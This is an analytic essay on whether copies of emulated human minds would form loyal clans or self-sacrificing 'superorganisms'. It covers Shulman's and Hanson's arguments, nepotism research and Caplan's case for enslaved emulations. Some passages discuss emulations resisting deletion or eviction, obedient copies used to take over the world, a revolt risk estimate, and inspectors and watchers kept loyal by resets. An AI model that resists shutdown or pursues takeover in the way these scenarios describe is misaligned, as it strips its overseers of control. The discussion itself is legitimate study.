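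Segal and Hershberger tested 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged from about 11 to 83. Fraternal twins are genetically no closer than other siblings, but like identical twins they are the same age and usually grow up together, so comparing the two groups removes some of the effect of a shared childhood. The type of twin was associated with how often and how consistently a pair cooperated. Identical twins cooperated more, according to *Social development of twins*, which cites the study.

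Identical twins may cooperate because they are socially close, rather than as a direct effect of shared genes. *News, Views and Comments* (1999), in the journal *Twin Research*, reports that most psychological studies find identical twins socially closer than fraternal twins. Segal and Hershberger looked at social closeness and similarity in IQ as possible explanations for the cooperation.

A later experiment tested a theory of why relatives help each other. Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Hamilton's rule in economic decision-making*, found support for a rule from evolutionary biology, which predicts that one individual will help another when

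*r · b > c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the other and *r* is their genetic relatedness. For identical twins *r* is 1, and for ordinary siblings it is a half. If a relative stands to gain 100, the rule predicts that someone will give up as much as 100 for an identical twin but only 50 for an ordinary brother or sister. The report of the study suggests that evolution may work indirectly here, by shaping social networks, norms and morality.

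Two copies of Ruth have an *r* of 1, as identical twins do, so genetic relatedness cannot explain why emulations would trust their clans more than people trust their identical twins. The extra trust would have to come from shared memories or the clan's institutions, neither of which twins have.

Researchers have also given twins the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount grows on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. Bownds (2008), in *Heritability of cooperative behavior*, describes a study that used the game to look for a genetic effect on cooperation. The study did not measure how far twins trust each other. If genes influence how cooperative people are, one twin's behaviour helps predict the other's, and a copy who also shares Ruth's memories should be even easier to predict. That supports Hanson's claim that copies would know what to expect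 from each other, but it is little evidence on whether they would treat each other better than they treat strangers.

Unlike copies, twins also grow up together, and much of their loyalty may come from that relationship. Ruth and her newest copy remember the same childhood, but they didn't spend it together, and they have no history of favours given and returned. A twin also has only one twin to keep track of, and can remember how her twin treated her last time. If there were a million copies of Ruth, each would never meet most of the others, and might deal with any one of them only once.

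## The case that clans would become self-sacrificing superorganisms

Copies who never meet could still act together if each cared more about the clan's aims than about her own survival. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of copies who felt this way. He calls these groups *superorganisms*, a term he takes from biology, where it refers to ant colonies and beehives.

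He argues from evolution that the more a group gains from cooperation, the stronger the selection for it. He therefore starts with what related emulations would gain if they let others delete them. He made a similar case about intelligent programs in general in an Oxford talk in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

### Restarting from the best hour

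People get tired, bored and distracted, and they produce nothing while they sleep. Shulman proposes saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the moment when she worked best. For each short task, her employer starts a copy from that saved state and deletes the copy when she finishes. The surgeon whose employer keeps restarting her after one night's sleep is an example. For a longer job, one copy reads the background material, the employer saves her state again, and copies started from the new state each do a short piece of the work.

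Shulman writes that this "might multiply emulation productivity severalfold" for tasks that take less than about an hour. He cites studies of sleep loss, rest breaks and long hospital shifts, which support his claim that performance varies, but he does not use them to calculate the gain.

By a rough calculation, a gain of that size could come mostly from cutting out sleep and leisure. If Ruth works eight hours in every twenty-four and averages 70 per cent of her best, a day of hardware yields the equivalent of 5.6 hours of her best work. Constant restarts would yield 24 hours, or about 4.3 times as much. Cutting out sleep and leisure would alone triple her output. Compared with a rival who works twelve hours a day at 90 per cent of her best, the gain falls to about 2.2 times.

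A superorganism's advantage would be smaller still against rivals who already use spurs, which don't require a superorganism. An emulation who refuses deletion might also accept retirement at a millionth of human speed. If one job produces a retired copy every hour, there will be 8,760 of them after a year, and running them all will cost less than 1 per cent of what the working copy costs, apart from storage. After a century, they would cost nearly as much as the worker. But for decades a clan could get most of the gain without asking anyone to die, so the economic case for short-lived copies is much stronger than the case for self-sacrifice.

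### Experiments on thousands of copies

Shulman treats the gain from restarts as a one-time boost and expects more from improvements that build on each other. A clan could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test the copies, use the best as the starting point for the next generation and delete the rest. If each generation were 2 per cent more productive than the last, productivity would double in 35 generations.

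Engineers could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these experiments to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make them more productive. Trial and error needs much less understanding of the brain than design does, so it could work even if engineers understand the brain too poorly to redesign a mind, as Hanson assumes.

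Self-sacrifice matters more here than for short tasks. A clan needs its hardware back after each round, and letting copies retire at a slower running speed would free most of it. But a copy who lets engineers try an untested change on her brain accepts a high risk of madness so that other copies can benefit, which is a much greater sacrifice than losing the memory of an afternoon.

Some discoveries would work on anyone, so rivals could adopt them, but others would depend on quirks of Ruth's mind and help only her copies. Shulman argues that the more idiosyncratic the discoveries are, the more a superorganism's lead will accumulate.

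The clan also has to recover the cost of the experiments, as with any training, and it can't if the improved emulation copies herself freely. Software companies rely on patents and copyright to prevent unlicensed copying, but Shulman expects far more piracy of emulations, because labour would be a much larger part of a firm's costs than software is now. The members of a superorganism would hold back from copying themselves because they all wanted the clan to profit. That would solve the problem A's clan of contract lawyers faced, where one disloyal copy could fill every vacancy in the trade.

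### Outbidding other emulations for hardware

Shulman thinks that once wages have fallen to subsistence, even a modest advantage is enough for one lineage to displace everyone else, much as A's copies displaced B's in contract law. The more productive lineage bids up the rent on computers until emulations who live on their wages can no longer afford the ones they run on. Shulman concludes that without regulation, superorganisms of some kind would come to make up most of the emulation population.

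Shulman had already asked how the losers would react, in a November 2008 sequel to his blog essay *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. In his example, a Google server farm houses millions of programmers copied from one person, Alice, who specialise in the same programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who know the new one, offer to do the work for less. The Alices can't pay their rent, so Google has to evict them. Shulman doubted that millions of closely related emulations would accept eviction without resisting, especially when most other emulations expected to be evicted soon too and might join the Alices.

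Shulman used the example against Hanson's scenario, in which human investors keep their wealth while emulations work for subsistence. That scenario would require whole lineages to accept eviction again and again. Shulman argued that if anyone could make emulations that obedient, someone could also use them to take control of the world. Hanson had written that people scanned for their sanity and earning power were "unlikely to be pathologically loyal", and pointed to twins who fight and ideologues who split into factions.

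The Alices also raise a difficulty for Shulman's later argument. A member of a superorganism accepts deletion because her clan will carry on, so she has no such reason to accept the end of the clan. If Alice's clan were a superorganism, its members might fight eviction harder than self-interested emulations would. Rivals with a small productivity advantage could then displace them only if somebody could enforce the rent.

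### How a clan could produce loyalty

Shulman expects loyalty to come from choosing the right originals, training and testing their copies, and replacing the copies before they change. He does not expect scanning alone to turn ordinary people into selfless workers.

The choice of originals would depend partly on what people think it takes to survive. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is psychological connectedness (direct links such as memories and intentions) and continuity (overlapping chains of those links), rather than strict identity. Someone who agrees might not mind if her employer deleted her and started a copy saved the night before. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives,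 and slightly fewer that she dies.

The survey only weakly supports Shulman's case, as he partly acknowledges. The traveller has a successor who remembers everything up to the moment she stepped into the machine, whereas a spur who stops at the end of the afternoon may leave behind only siblings who split from her that morning and don't remember her afternoon. A philosopher's answer on a questionnaire is also weak evidence of what she would do a minute before her own deletion.

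Other people might fear death but accept it anyway. Shulman compares them to a soldier who would die for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. He adds that people who judge actions by their results might agree to be deleted if their replacements would do more good. He thinks the best candidates would combine some of these views with high productivity.

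Training could then strengthen the loyalty, and Shulman gives a reason why even a fairly selfish emulation would want it to. Suppose emulation A is about to split into two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. Later, B can give up 10 so that C gains 30. A would want B to do this, because the two copies would gain 20 between them. But B will refuse if she cares only about herself, and so would C in the same position. A therefore has a reason to make each copy care equally about both of them before she splits, even if she cares nothing for her own siblings.

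This loyalty extends only to copies descended from the emulation that arranged it. If the first shipping lawyer in Ruth's clan trains herself this way before she is copied, the 600 shipping lawyers will care about each other but need not care about the patent lawyers. For the whole clan to be loyal, Ruth's first emulation would have to train herself this way before she is first copied. Otherwise the argument is a reason to expect internally loyal subclans that compete with each other.

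The clan would test copies to see whether the training had worked. Hanson also expects clans to test members in simulations, but Shulman adds direct observation of the emulation's software and relies much more on saved states. If a clan tests copies of one saved state, the results apply to every fresh copy it starts from that state. Even if 10,000 test copies all refused a bribe, though, the clan could be 95 per cent confident only that no more than about 3 in 10,000 would take one in similar circumstances. A police force of a million could then include up to about 300 corrupt officers, and more if criminals found an approach the testers had not tried.

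Even a loyal copy may change with experience. Shulman proposes that members agree to be deleted after a limited time, so that fresh copies of the tested state can replace them before their values drift. But a fresh copy lacks whatever her predecessor learned. If an officer spends a month getting to know a district, her clan can replace her with the old state and lose that knowledge, or save her new state and test it again. Frequent replacement would therefore suit a guard better than a diplomat, whose work depends more on what she learns on the job.

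Willingness to accept deletion also does not give copies the same aims, just as soldiers on opposite sides of a war may all be willing to die. Ruth might happily end a spur every evening and still vote against her clan's proposals. Shulman's definition of a superorganism requires shared aims as well as self-sacrifice, but the gain from restarts depends only on copies' willingness to be deleted. A firm that owned Ruth's saved state could collect that gain even if her copies shared no aims. The stronger reason to expect agreement is that all the copies start from one tested state, and this applies best when they work briefly and then stop.

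### A war that kills 90 per cent of the attackers

A government could forbid this, but Shulman thinks competition between countries would make a ban hard to keep. If economies doubled every few weeks, as he considers possible, a country that allowed self-sacrificing emulations could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their bans to keep up. If they didn't, the leading country might become strong enough to disarm them.

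*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* describes one way for such a lead to grow. The first project that could run emulations of its engineers for less than a human's wage could put many copies to work on making emulations cheaper. Hanson objected in the comments that a profitable product gives its maker wealth, but everyone else with wealth can invest in research too. Shulman answered that as long as only the project knew how to make cost-effective emulations, it would get a far higher return on research than anyone else.

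A country of superorganisms might also be more willing to start a war. Shulman imagines two powers, one populated by superorganisms and the other by emulations who care mainly about themselves. Each can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-interested emulations have a strong reason not to strike, because each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. Members of the superorganisms see the loss of nine in ten as no worse than ordinary deletion and replacement. The survivors can build new hardware with the spoils and fill it with copies. If they doubled their numbers every four weeks, they would regain their original population in about thirteen weeks.

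Backups would narrow the difference between self-interested emulations and superorganisms. If a self-interested emulation lost her computer but had a recent backup stored safely, she might lose only a few minutes of memory and have to wait for a new computer. She would still have more to fear, because she needs her own file to survive and somebody to pay for running it, while a superorganism can rebuild from a few saved states.

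The example also leaves out other countries. An attacker who had lost 90 per cent of her forces would be an easy target for a third country during those thirteen weeks. Even if enemies could not deter a superorganism by threatening its members, they could deter it by threatening its archives or its goals. The example gives a good reason to think that threats to kill people would deter superorganisms less, but a much weaker reason to expect superorganisms to attack.

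### A treaty policed by copies from both sides

The same willingness to stop and start again could help rivals keep the peace. Shulman describes two countries that distrust each other, each governed by copies from a different superorganism. They want to restrict a dangerous technology, but neither will sign an agreement unless it can inspect the other, and neither wants foreign inspectors to learn its military secrets.

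Two countries with a treaty could send joint inspection teams with copies from both governments. Each team would run inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering, and all the members could check what the team saw and heard. The team would observe and test everyone in both countries for violations of the treaty. Every member would have her own way to alert the outside world, so one side could not silence the other's inspectors. The countries could require all messages to be short and public, which would make it hard to hide a code in them. They would regularly return the inspectors to earlier saved states, so an inspector who had seen a missile base would not go home remembering where it was.

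Hanson's sealed box, in which two copies discuss a secret and send out only "yes" or "no", works similarly. Each government relies on inspectors copied from people it already trusts, and controls what they can take away with them. Shulman's version is more demanding, because the inspectors have to watch whole countries and both governments have to trust the computers that run them. A government that wanted an excuse for war could also tell its inspectors to report a violation that never happened. The other side's inspectors could deny it in public, but the treaty would need a rule for settling the dispute.

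The two governments need inspectors who will accept being reset and who will stay loyal to the side that sent them, but the governments don't need to share the same values. Shulman's treaty example therefore requires less of copies than his war example does, and is the more convincing of the two.

### From superorganism to singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Shulman describes two ways for superorganisms to create a singleton. A country with a large enough lead could disarm the others, or many superorganisms could join a treaty like the one above and expand it until it covered the world.

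Either kind of singleton would have unusually reliable staff. Billions of copies made from a few tested emulation states could run the army, the police and the civil service, and replacing them regularly would keep their ideology from changing. Shulman suggests that a government could assign one such copy to watch every other resident. Watchers running at the same speed as the people they watched would use half of the country's hardware, but running them only part of the time could use much less.

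These officials could enforce whatever their superiors wanted. Shulman's examples include a ban on weapons of mass destruction, limits on copying and experimentation, a liberal democratic constitution, and "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Human dictatorships have often weakened when soldiers or officials stopped obeying. A state that kept replacing its staff with fresh, loyal copies would be much less vulnerable to such disobedience.

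Bostrom had named two ways emulations could ruin humanity's long-term future. Emulations with objectionable values might take over the world, or unrestrained competition among emulations might eliminate most of what people value, including happiness, humour and conscious experience. Shulman argues that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create, which raises the risk of such a takeover but lowers the risk from competition, since a singleton could restrain it.

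Competition is dangerous in his account because a clan that falls behind risks its survival. For example, a change to the emulation software might make workers 5 per cent more productive but give them a small chance of insanity or of a change in values. A cautious clan could refuse it, but rivals who accepted it would outbid the clan for hardware. After many such changes, the survivors might be very productive but care about nothing their ancestors would recognise as worthwhile. A singleton could forbid the change for everyone, so the cautious clan could keep its values without risking its survival.

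But the same competition would continue while the singleton was forming. Shulman warns that emulations might have quite inhuman values by the time they could cooperate worldwide, and would then use the singleton to protect those values. He therefore suggests that people carefully select, test and cultivate the earliest emulations, in the hope that benevolent ones will form the superorganisms and the singleton. Whether this would work depends on how fast values change compared with how fast coordination improves, and Shulman does not estimate either. He calls the paper a very brief sketch and asks for more rigorous analysis.

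### Shulman's replies in 2011

Hanson responded to the paper in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*, which argues that contracts agreed before copying would secure most of the same gains. Readers of the forum LessWrong discussed the post in *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, and Shulman answered three points from one reader. His answers did not address Hanson's argument about contracts.

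The reader thought other kinds of intelligent machines would be doing most of the world's thinking before anyone could emulate a brain. Shulman agreed that emulations would probably not come first. He said the paper explored what would follow if they did, and that some of it also applied to other cases.

The reader also called the section on unrestrained competition paranoid, arguing that advanced organisms would be more likely to trade than to fight. Shulman referred him to Hanson's paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, in which competition to settle space selects for colonists who spend nearly everything they can reach on spreading faster, leaving little for lives worth living. This is a fair answer, because the waste comes from a race for unclaimed resources and could happen even if the colonists never fought.

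Finally, the reader suggested that a monopolies commission might break up any organisation that threatened to unify the world. Shulman replied that a commission able to overcome every local challenge to its authority would itself be a singleton, and the reader accepted this. By that definition, a singleton could be a regulator that leaves people alone unless they try to seize power, or a police state with a watcher for every resident. Shulman's argument that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create therefore does not settle how much freedom people would have under one.

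## The case that clans would be limited or suppressed

Hanson expects copies to trust their clans but not to die for a clan's aims. In his 2011 reply to Shulman, he argues that large groups rarely share values closely and can get most of the benefits of cooperation without doing so. He also expects firms and cities to see clans as a threat and to limit their influence.

### Why shared values may not scale

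In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson notes that the parts of one brain share aims more closely than the members of a family do, and that the members of a team or firm agree more than the citizens of a nation. Loyalty has long helped groups of every size to win, yet large groups have achieved much less of it than small ones. He infers that agreement on values is hard to achieve, especially on a large scale.

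Copies might be an exception, because they start with the same values. Hanson suspects that Shulman thinks of a mind's values as a small file, and that installing the same file in every part of a large system is no harder than installing a different one in each part. Hanson doubts that values can be separated so easily from the rest of a mind. If one of Ruth's copies negotiates for shipowners for ten years, she learns which arguments work, but she may also come to believe that shipowners deserve to win. Her clan might find it hard to detect that change in her values and reverse it without losing the skill.

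Copies can agree perfectly on values and still coordinate poorly. Suppose two copies of Ruth, managers in Singapore and Rotterdam, both care only about the clan's profit. Each hears about the same 10,000 openings for shipping lawyers and starts 10,000 copies, so the clan has twice as many lawyers as jobs. The managers needed to talk to each other, and more loyalty would not have helped.

Shulman's plan to keep replacing copies with fresh ones from a tested state has another drawback. Copies who work at different tasks adapt to them, and Hanson sees no easy way to merge their minds into one that has all the adaptations, such as a Ruth who knows both shipping law and patent law. The clan would instead have to train one copy in both subjects, which would take two years at a year each, and a hundred subjects would take her a century. A copy who is adequate at everything may also be worse at each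 job than a specialist. A superorganism could keep a separate saved state for each trade, but it would then have to test a hundred kinds of copy and check that their values still matched.

Hanson also doubts that testing and selection could make people much more loyal without weakening other traits. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped humans to fit into loyal teams, so he expects any further gain in loyalty to reduce something else, such as mental agility. This objection is weaker than the others. Evolution could not restart a person from the hour when she was most loyal, but a clan could, so it may be able to increase loyalty somewhat with little loss in other traits.

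### Terms agreed before copying

Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains that Shulman attributes to self-sacrifice. Before Ruth makes a copy, she can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and die when she can no longer pay to live. Hanson compares the copy to a farmer who faced starvation if he could not get enough food from his land, and who often lost out to neighbours who used theirs better. The market would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but producing them would take much less selection than producing members of a superorganism.

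A copy who remembers agreeing to the terms may still resist when she runs out of money, as Shulman's evicted programmers might, so somebody has to enforce the terms. Hanson answers that emulations need property rights anyway, to stop copies from other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and that applying the same rights within a clan would add little to the cost. This is a good answer for rent, but it is less convincing for the illegal copying that worried Shulman, because a worker may have access to her own file that an outside thief lacks. Few self-interested emulations would also agree to terms under which the copy will probably go mad in an experiment.

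In a note added to the post, Hanson conceded that workers who are all copies of one intensely trained emulation would find it easier to agree on values and could coordinate "a bit better". He saw no particular reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

But the concession may cover a very large group. If A's copies do all the contract law, a million of them could be doing the same job. Nations agree less than families partly because their members differ more, whereas a million fresh copies of one trained lawyer need not differ from one another more than a thousand would.

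### Why employers would watch for clans

An employer might worry about even a small advantage in cooperation if her staff used it against her. Hanson writes in *Beware Extended Family* that in most farming societies, clans organised production, marriage, politics, war, law and insurance. People trusted their own clan and felt little obligation to treat outsiders fairly. An industrial economy needs people who will move to a new city, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers.

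In *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson argues that industrial societies gave up the extra cooperation of clans to gain this flexibility, and that the exchange was a huge net win. He expects emulations to make a similar choice. In his view, failures to cooperate in games like the prisoner's dilemma are only a tiny fraction of what goes wrong in a modern economy, and people already have talk and reputation to deal with them. He thinks clans would make other problems worse, particularly bad matches between workers and jobs.

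Suppose one of Ruth's copies runs a firm's legal department and needs a tax lawyer. Another Ruth, who knows a little tax law, would do work worth 105 a year. A specialist from another clan would do work worth 120. Either would be paid 103 and cost 100 to run. If the manager hires the other Ruth, the clan gains 3 a year, and the firm gets 15 less than it would by hiring the specialist.

*The Age of Em* predicts that clan nepotism would cause emulations more trouble than family nepotism causes people today, and that emulations would need strong policies to suppress it. Hanson adds that nepotism could make professional experts less reliable. If an auditor and the managers she audits belong to the same clan, outsiders have good reason to doubt her report. He therefore expects emulations to rely less on such experts.

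### Coalitions of clans

Avoiding dependence on any one clan does not stop several from joining forces. Hanson warns that shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high costs from lobbying and policy changes.

Coalitions of clans might shift. Suppose that five clans each hold a fifth of a city's votes and that the city has 100 to spend. Three clans can outvote the other two and take about 33 each. The two losers can then offer one of the winners 40 to change sides and still have 30 each. The two clans now excluded can make a similar offer, and so on. Human voters form factions too, but a clan is a faction from the start, and its members will always be copies of the same person.

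Giving every emulation one vote would let clans create voters by making copies. For the price of one ordinary worker, a clan could run a thousand voters at a thousandth of human speed. Hanson thinks that one vote each would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed is feasible but requires intrusive monitoring. Weighting by speed would give the thousand slow copies one vote between them, but the five clans in the example could still trade their votes.

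Hanson expects emulations to try many policies against clan coalitions. Some institutions he discusses elsewhere in the book might help. If a city chose a random jury of voters for each decision, lobbyists would not know in advance whom to lobby. The city could also allocate space and utilities by auction, leaving less for coalitions to fight over.

### What families and family firms show

Historical research gives some support to the idea that weaker clans helped produce modern societies. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad, Beauchamp and Henrich (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, studied the medieval Western Church, whose bans on marriage between relatives weakened Europe's extended families. They combined 24 psychological measures with data on kinship and on how long populations had been under the Church's influence. Longer exposure was associated with weaker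 kinship ties, more individualism, less conformity and more trust in strangers. They found this pattern across countries, among European regions and among individuals from different cultural backgrounds.

These are correlations, and they concern attitudes. Hanson's argument also depends on weak clans making economies richer. In *#DevTalks*, a series from Harvard's Growth Lab, a speaker describes research on that link. The research measures kinship intensity by the presence of clans, cousin marriage and rules about where couples live, and relates it to output in more than 1,500 regions of 84 countries. This comparison doesn't establish whether weak kinship or wealth came first, because people who grow richer and move to cities may need their relatives less.

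Research on firms is closer to the problem an emulation's employer would face. Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, scored management at 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Poor management was more common where competition was weak and where family owners had passed control to the eldest son.

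Nepotism also affects ordinary jobs. The European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) describes a study that used data from non-family firms to predict employees' ranks from their qualifications. In family firms, the owners' relatives held higher positions than predicted, and other employees held lower ones. Family firms also paid less for equivalent talent, especially at the top. In Danish data that ECGI discusses elsewhere, family firms employed less talented workers on average, particularly in management and other highly skilled jobs.

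But an eldest son is a poor comparison for a copy, because he may lack his father's ability. A founder who hands her firm to a recent copy of herself gets a successor as able as she is, and a shipping lawyer who favours her own subclan hires people about as good as herself. Clan nepotism would therefore put fewer incompetent people in charge than family nepotism does. The damage would come from mismatched skills, as with the tax lawyer, and from insiders who divert money to their group. Bramoulle and Goyal, in *Favoritism*, see this diversion as the purpose of favouritism and find that favouritism is easier to sustain in small, homogeneous groups. Ruth's clan is homogeneous but could have a million members, so favouritism might take hold more easily in a subclan.

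Noe (2015) models family firms in which relatives care about each other in proportion to their genetic relatedness. In the model, closer kinship always weakens monitoring. It leads to nepotistic hiring when owners set managers' pay to align their incentives, but never when the labour market sets their pay. If competition determines emulations' wages, as Hanson expects, the model implies that copies would supervise each other laxly but would not favour each other in hiring.

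Industrial economies leave plenty of room for family favouritism. Nearly a third of Americans work at the same firm as a parent before they turn 30, according to Harvard Magazine's *Nepotism's Impact in the Job Market*. An emulation economy might restrain clans to a similar degree and still have a lot of clan hiring.

### Copies compared with cousins

In some ways copies would be easier to police than cousins. An employer today may not know that two applicants with different surnames are cousins. Hanson expects emulations to be able to verify each other's identities, and to want reliable records of who was copied from whom. A firm with those records would know which employees belonged to Ruth's clan, and could, for example, stop any clan from holding more than a tenth of its management jobs.

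A firm could also test its managers for bias. After a manager chose between two job candidates, the firm could start a copy of her from a state saved that morning and give it the same files with the candidates' names and clans removed. If the copy chose differently, the firm would have some evidence of favouritism. The test would fail if the manager could recognise another member of her clan by the way she writes.

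The medieval Church weakened clans by banning cousin marriage, but this method would not work on copies. When cousins cannot marry each other, they marry outsiders, and family ties thin out over the generations. Genetic relatedness falls from one eighth between first cousins to one thirty-second between second cousins, whereas copies remain genetically identical however many there are. An authority could ration copying, but that would also ration the cheap labour that makes emulations worth having.

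Copies can also favour each other without conspiring. If one copy of a person buys legal services and another sells them, each can guess what the other would do, so they may leave no messages for an investigator to find. Two cousins who wanted to rig a contract would usually have to discuss it.

Limits on hiring would also cost money. If A's copies are 3 per cent more productive than the next best lawyers, a firm that lets them fill only a third of its legal jobs gives up about 2 per cent of its legal output. A firm would accept that only if clan nepotism cost it more. Restricting only the few jobs in which favouritism does the most harm, such as hiring, purchasing and auditing, makes more sense. Such rules would reduce a clan's influence while leaving its copies with most of the ordinary work.

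### Clans where the state is weak

These rules need someone to enforce them. The legal historian Mark Weiner argues in *The Paradox of Modern Individualism* that clans flourish where states are weak, because people who cannot rely on public institutions turn to their relatives. He cites Afghanistan and Somalia, and sees the same pattern in the Mafia and drug gangs. Clans offer solidarity and a degree of economic equality, but they leave people little freedom. Weiner thinks only a strong state can turn clans into something like clubs.

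The economist Arnold Kling, responding to Weiner, cites a rival account by James Bennett and Michael Lotus. They argue that extended families have been weak in Anglo-Saxon culture for nearly 1,500 years, since long before the modern state. If they are right, people with that background might not return to clans as soon as a government weakened, and emulations scanned from them might keep the same habits.

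Kling also describes a theory in which powerful groups keep order by forming a coalition and extracting wealth from everyone else. Each group stays because it gains more as a member than it would by fighting. The largest emulation clans could form such a coalition, and smaller clans might find it harder to break up than one that changed every year.

If Weiner is right, some of the arrangements that make clans useful to lenders and courts would also make the clans harder to control. A city that fined Ruth's whole clan for one copy's crime would spend less on police, but it would also give her copies a reason to obey the clan's leaders.

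Public insurance might weaken clans at less cost. IGC (2025) reports that business owners hire relatives partly because their families expect it, and suggests that cash transfers or social insurance could ease that pressure. A city could guarantee every emulation a slow retirement at little cost, which would give Ruth's clan less reason to find jobs for members who could no longer compete.

### Loyalty to an owner

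Bryan Caplan doubts that emulations would have clan politics. In his review of *The Age of Em*, he asks why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Hanson reports in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that Caplan expects emulations to group, identify and organise only as commanded. A million copies of Ruth with one owner would then act together, but on the owner's behalf. If a hundred rival firms each owned 10,000 copies, the copies would compete whenever their owners did.

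Caplan (2016) argues that most humans would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them, and their creators would choose whom to copy for profit. He thinks an owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is ignorance of what they can do. He points out that an owner who threatens to kill every slave who can't match the best tenth has to kill the other nine tenths. But copies have nearly the same abilities, so an owner could threaten a few dozen copies of one worker with death, see what they achieve and hold all the other copies to that standard. Caplan adds that docile workers would be even more profitable, because nobody would have to spend resources on frightening them.

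In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey replied that Caplan's approach works only if tasks stay fairly uniform. If a human checks once a day on an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, the emulation experiences nearly three years unsupervised between checks. McCluskey compared such workers to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. The owner could appoint fast emulations as overseers, but would then need a way to keep them loyal.

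In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson argues that fear would not get the best work out of emulations. Threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour, he says, and the few hundred most productive people today have quite different motives. Caplan objects that those people are free to quit, and points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked quickly in fear of execution. One weapons programme is little evidence about ordinary jobs, but Caplan is right that studies of free workers cannot establish how people would behave if they could not leave.

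After reading more about the economics of slavery, Hanson concluded in *The Future of Slavery* that full control over workers suits simple jobs such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. For complex jobs, he thinks an owner does better by letting workers keep some income and discretion, and that ordinary debt would usually be good enough. He also argued that slaves were usually a minority, about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some statements in this review were wrong. The figure for the South is too low, since the 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves among about twelve million people in the slave states.

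The historical share may matter little. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill a whole sector. He expects the first scans to be of volunteers, because scanning would destroy the brain and, as he notes in *Caplan Debate Status*, the volunteers would expect decent treatment. That protects them at first, but it cannot bind whoever later controls their saved states.

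### What a slave would be worth

Hanson also replies that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, an argument that does not depend on psychology. Caplan himself explains, in lecture notes quoted on Econlib (2012), that a slave has a positive price because the owner keeps the difference between the market wage and the cost of upkeep. If a free copy of Ruth earns 103 a year and costs 100 to run, the owner of an enslaved copy can gain at most 3 a year. Monitoring her and preventing her escape would have to cost less than that, and a small loss of motivation could wipe out the gain.

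This reply depends on how close wages come to subsistence. At a wage of 400, the top of Hanson's forecast range, an owner could gain 300 a year, enough to pay for a lot of monitoring. Part of the 300 might go towards the cost of training, which a lender could recover from a free worker without owning her, but the rest would be an incentive to enslave workers.

Low wages also give firms no reason to stop preferring obedient employees, and may even strengthen the preference. If the best lawyers differ in productivity by only 3 per cent, a slightly slower lawyer who saves her employer 4 per cent in supervision could win the legal market. Owners who fear a revolt have a further reason to want obedience. Caplan calculates that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humans' property, the risk would reach about 40 per cent in one human year, because so many generations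 would pass.

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson answers that docility offers employers little benefit. Psychologists treat it as part of passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. But these correlations only hold on average, and an employer choosing from billions of people needs only one who is both able and obedient. That person's copies might earn wages, own their computers and belong to a clan, yet still side with their employer against the clan.

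## Whether copies of one person would stay loyal to each other

Hanson's trusting clans, Shulman's superorganisms and the nepotism that firms might fear all require a copy to sometimes put her siblings' interests ahead of her own. Having the same mind as her siblings doesn't guarantee that she would, because two people with exactly the same preferences can still want incompatible things.

### The same words about different people

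Suppose Ruth wants to go on living in her house with her husband, and a technician then copies her. Both Ruths now say "I want to live in my house with my husband", but each means herself. A preference that two exact copies hold about different individuals is a *self-regarding preference*. Only one Ruth can have the house, so they rank the possible outcomes in opposite orders.

Ruth also wants a law that makes shipowners pay for oil spills. This is a shared aim, because both copies want the law and passing it once would satisfy them both. Copying Ruth duplicates both her shared aims and her self-regarding preferences, and most people have plenty of each.

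The debate about clans has often blurred the difference between identical motivations and shared aims. In 1994 Hanson used "values" to mean all of a person's preferences, desires and moral convictions. Shulman writes that copies with "stable identical motivations" could solve collective action problems even without laws to constrain them. But two copies of a thief have identical motivations, and each wants to steal from the other. Shulman's conclusion holds only for copies whose motives are mostly shared aims, as his definition of a superorganism requires. A reader commenting on *Shulman On Superorgs* pointed out that emulations who all put the individual first have a value in common but would not make much of a superorganism, and neither would a population of psychopaths.

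Being alike can even make a dispute harder to settle. Strangers can often trade because one cares more about the house and the other about the money. The two Ruths value the house equally, so neither is the obvious buyer, but each knows what it is worth to the other. If each values it at 100, the one who keeps it can pay the other 50 and they come out even, but they can't settle who gets Daniel that way.

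### Who keeps the house

In Hanson's 1994 example, the original keeps the spouse, job and paintings. He later proposed handling conflicts by agreeing terms before copying. Ruth can do this calmly because there is still only one of her. If she thinks she is equally likely to wake up as either copy, she has a reason to make the terms fair, perhaps by promising half her savings to whichever copy does not get the house.

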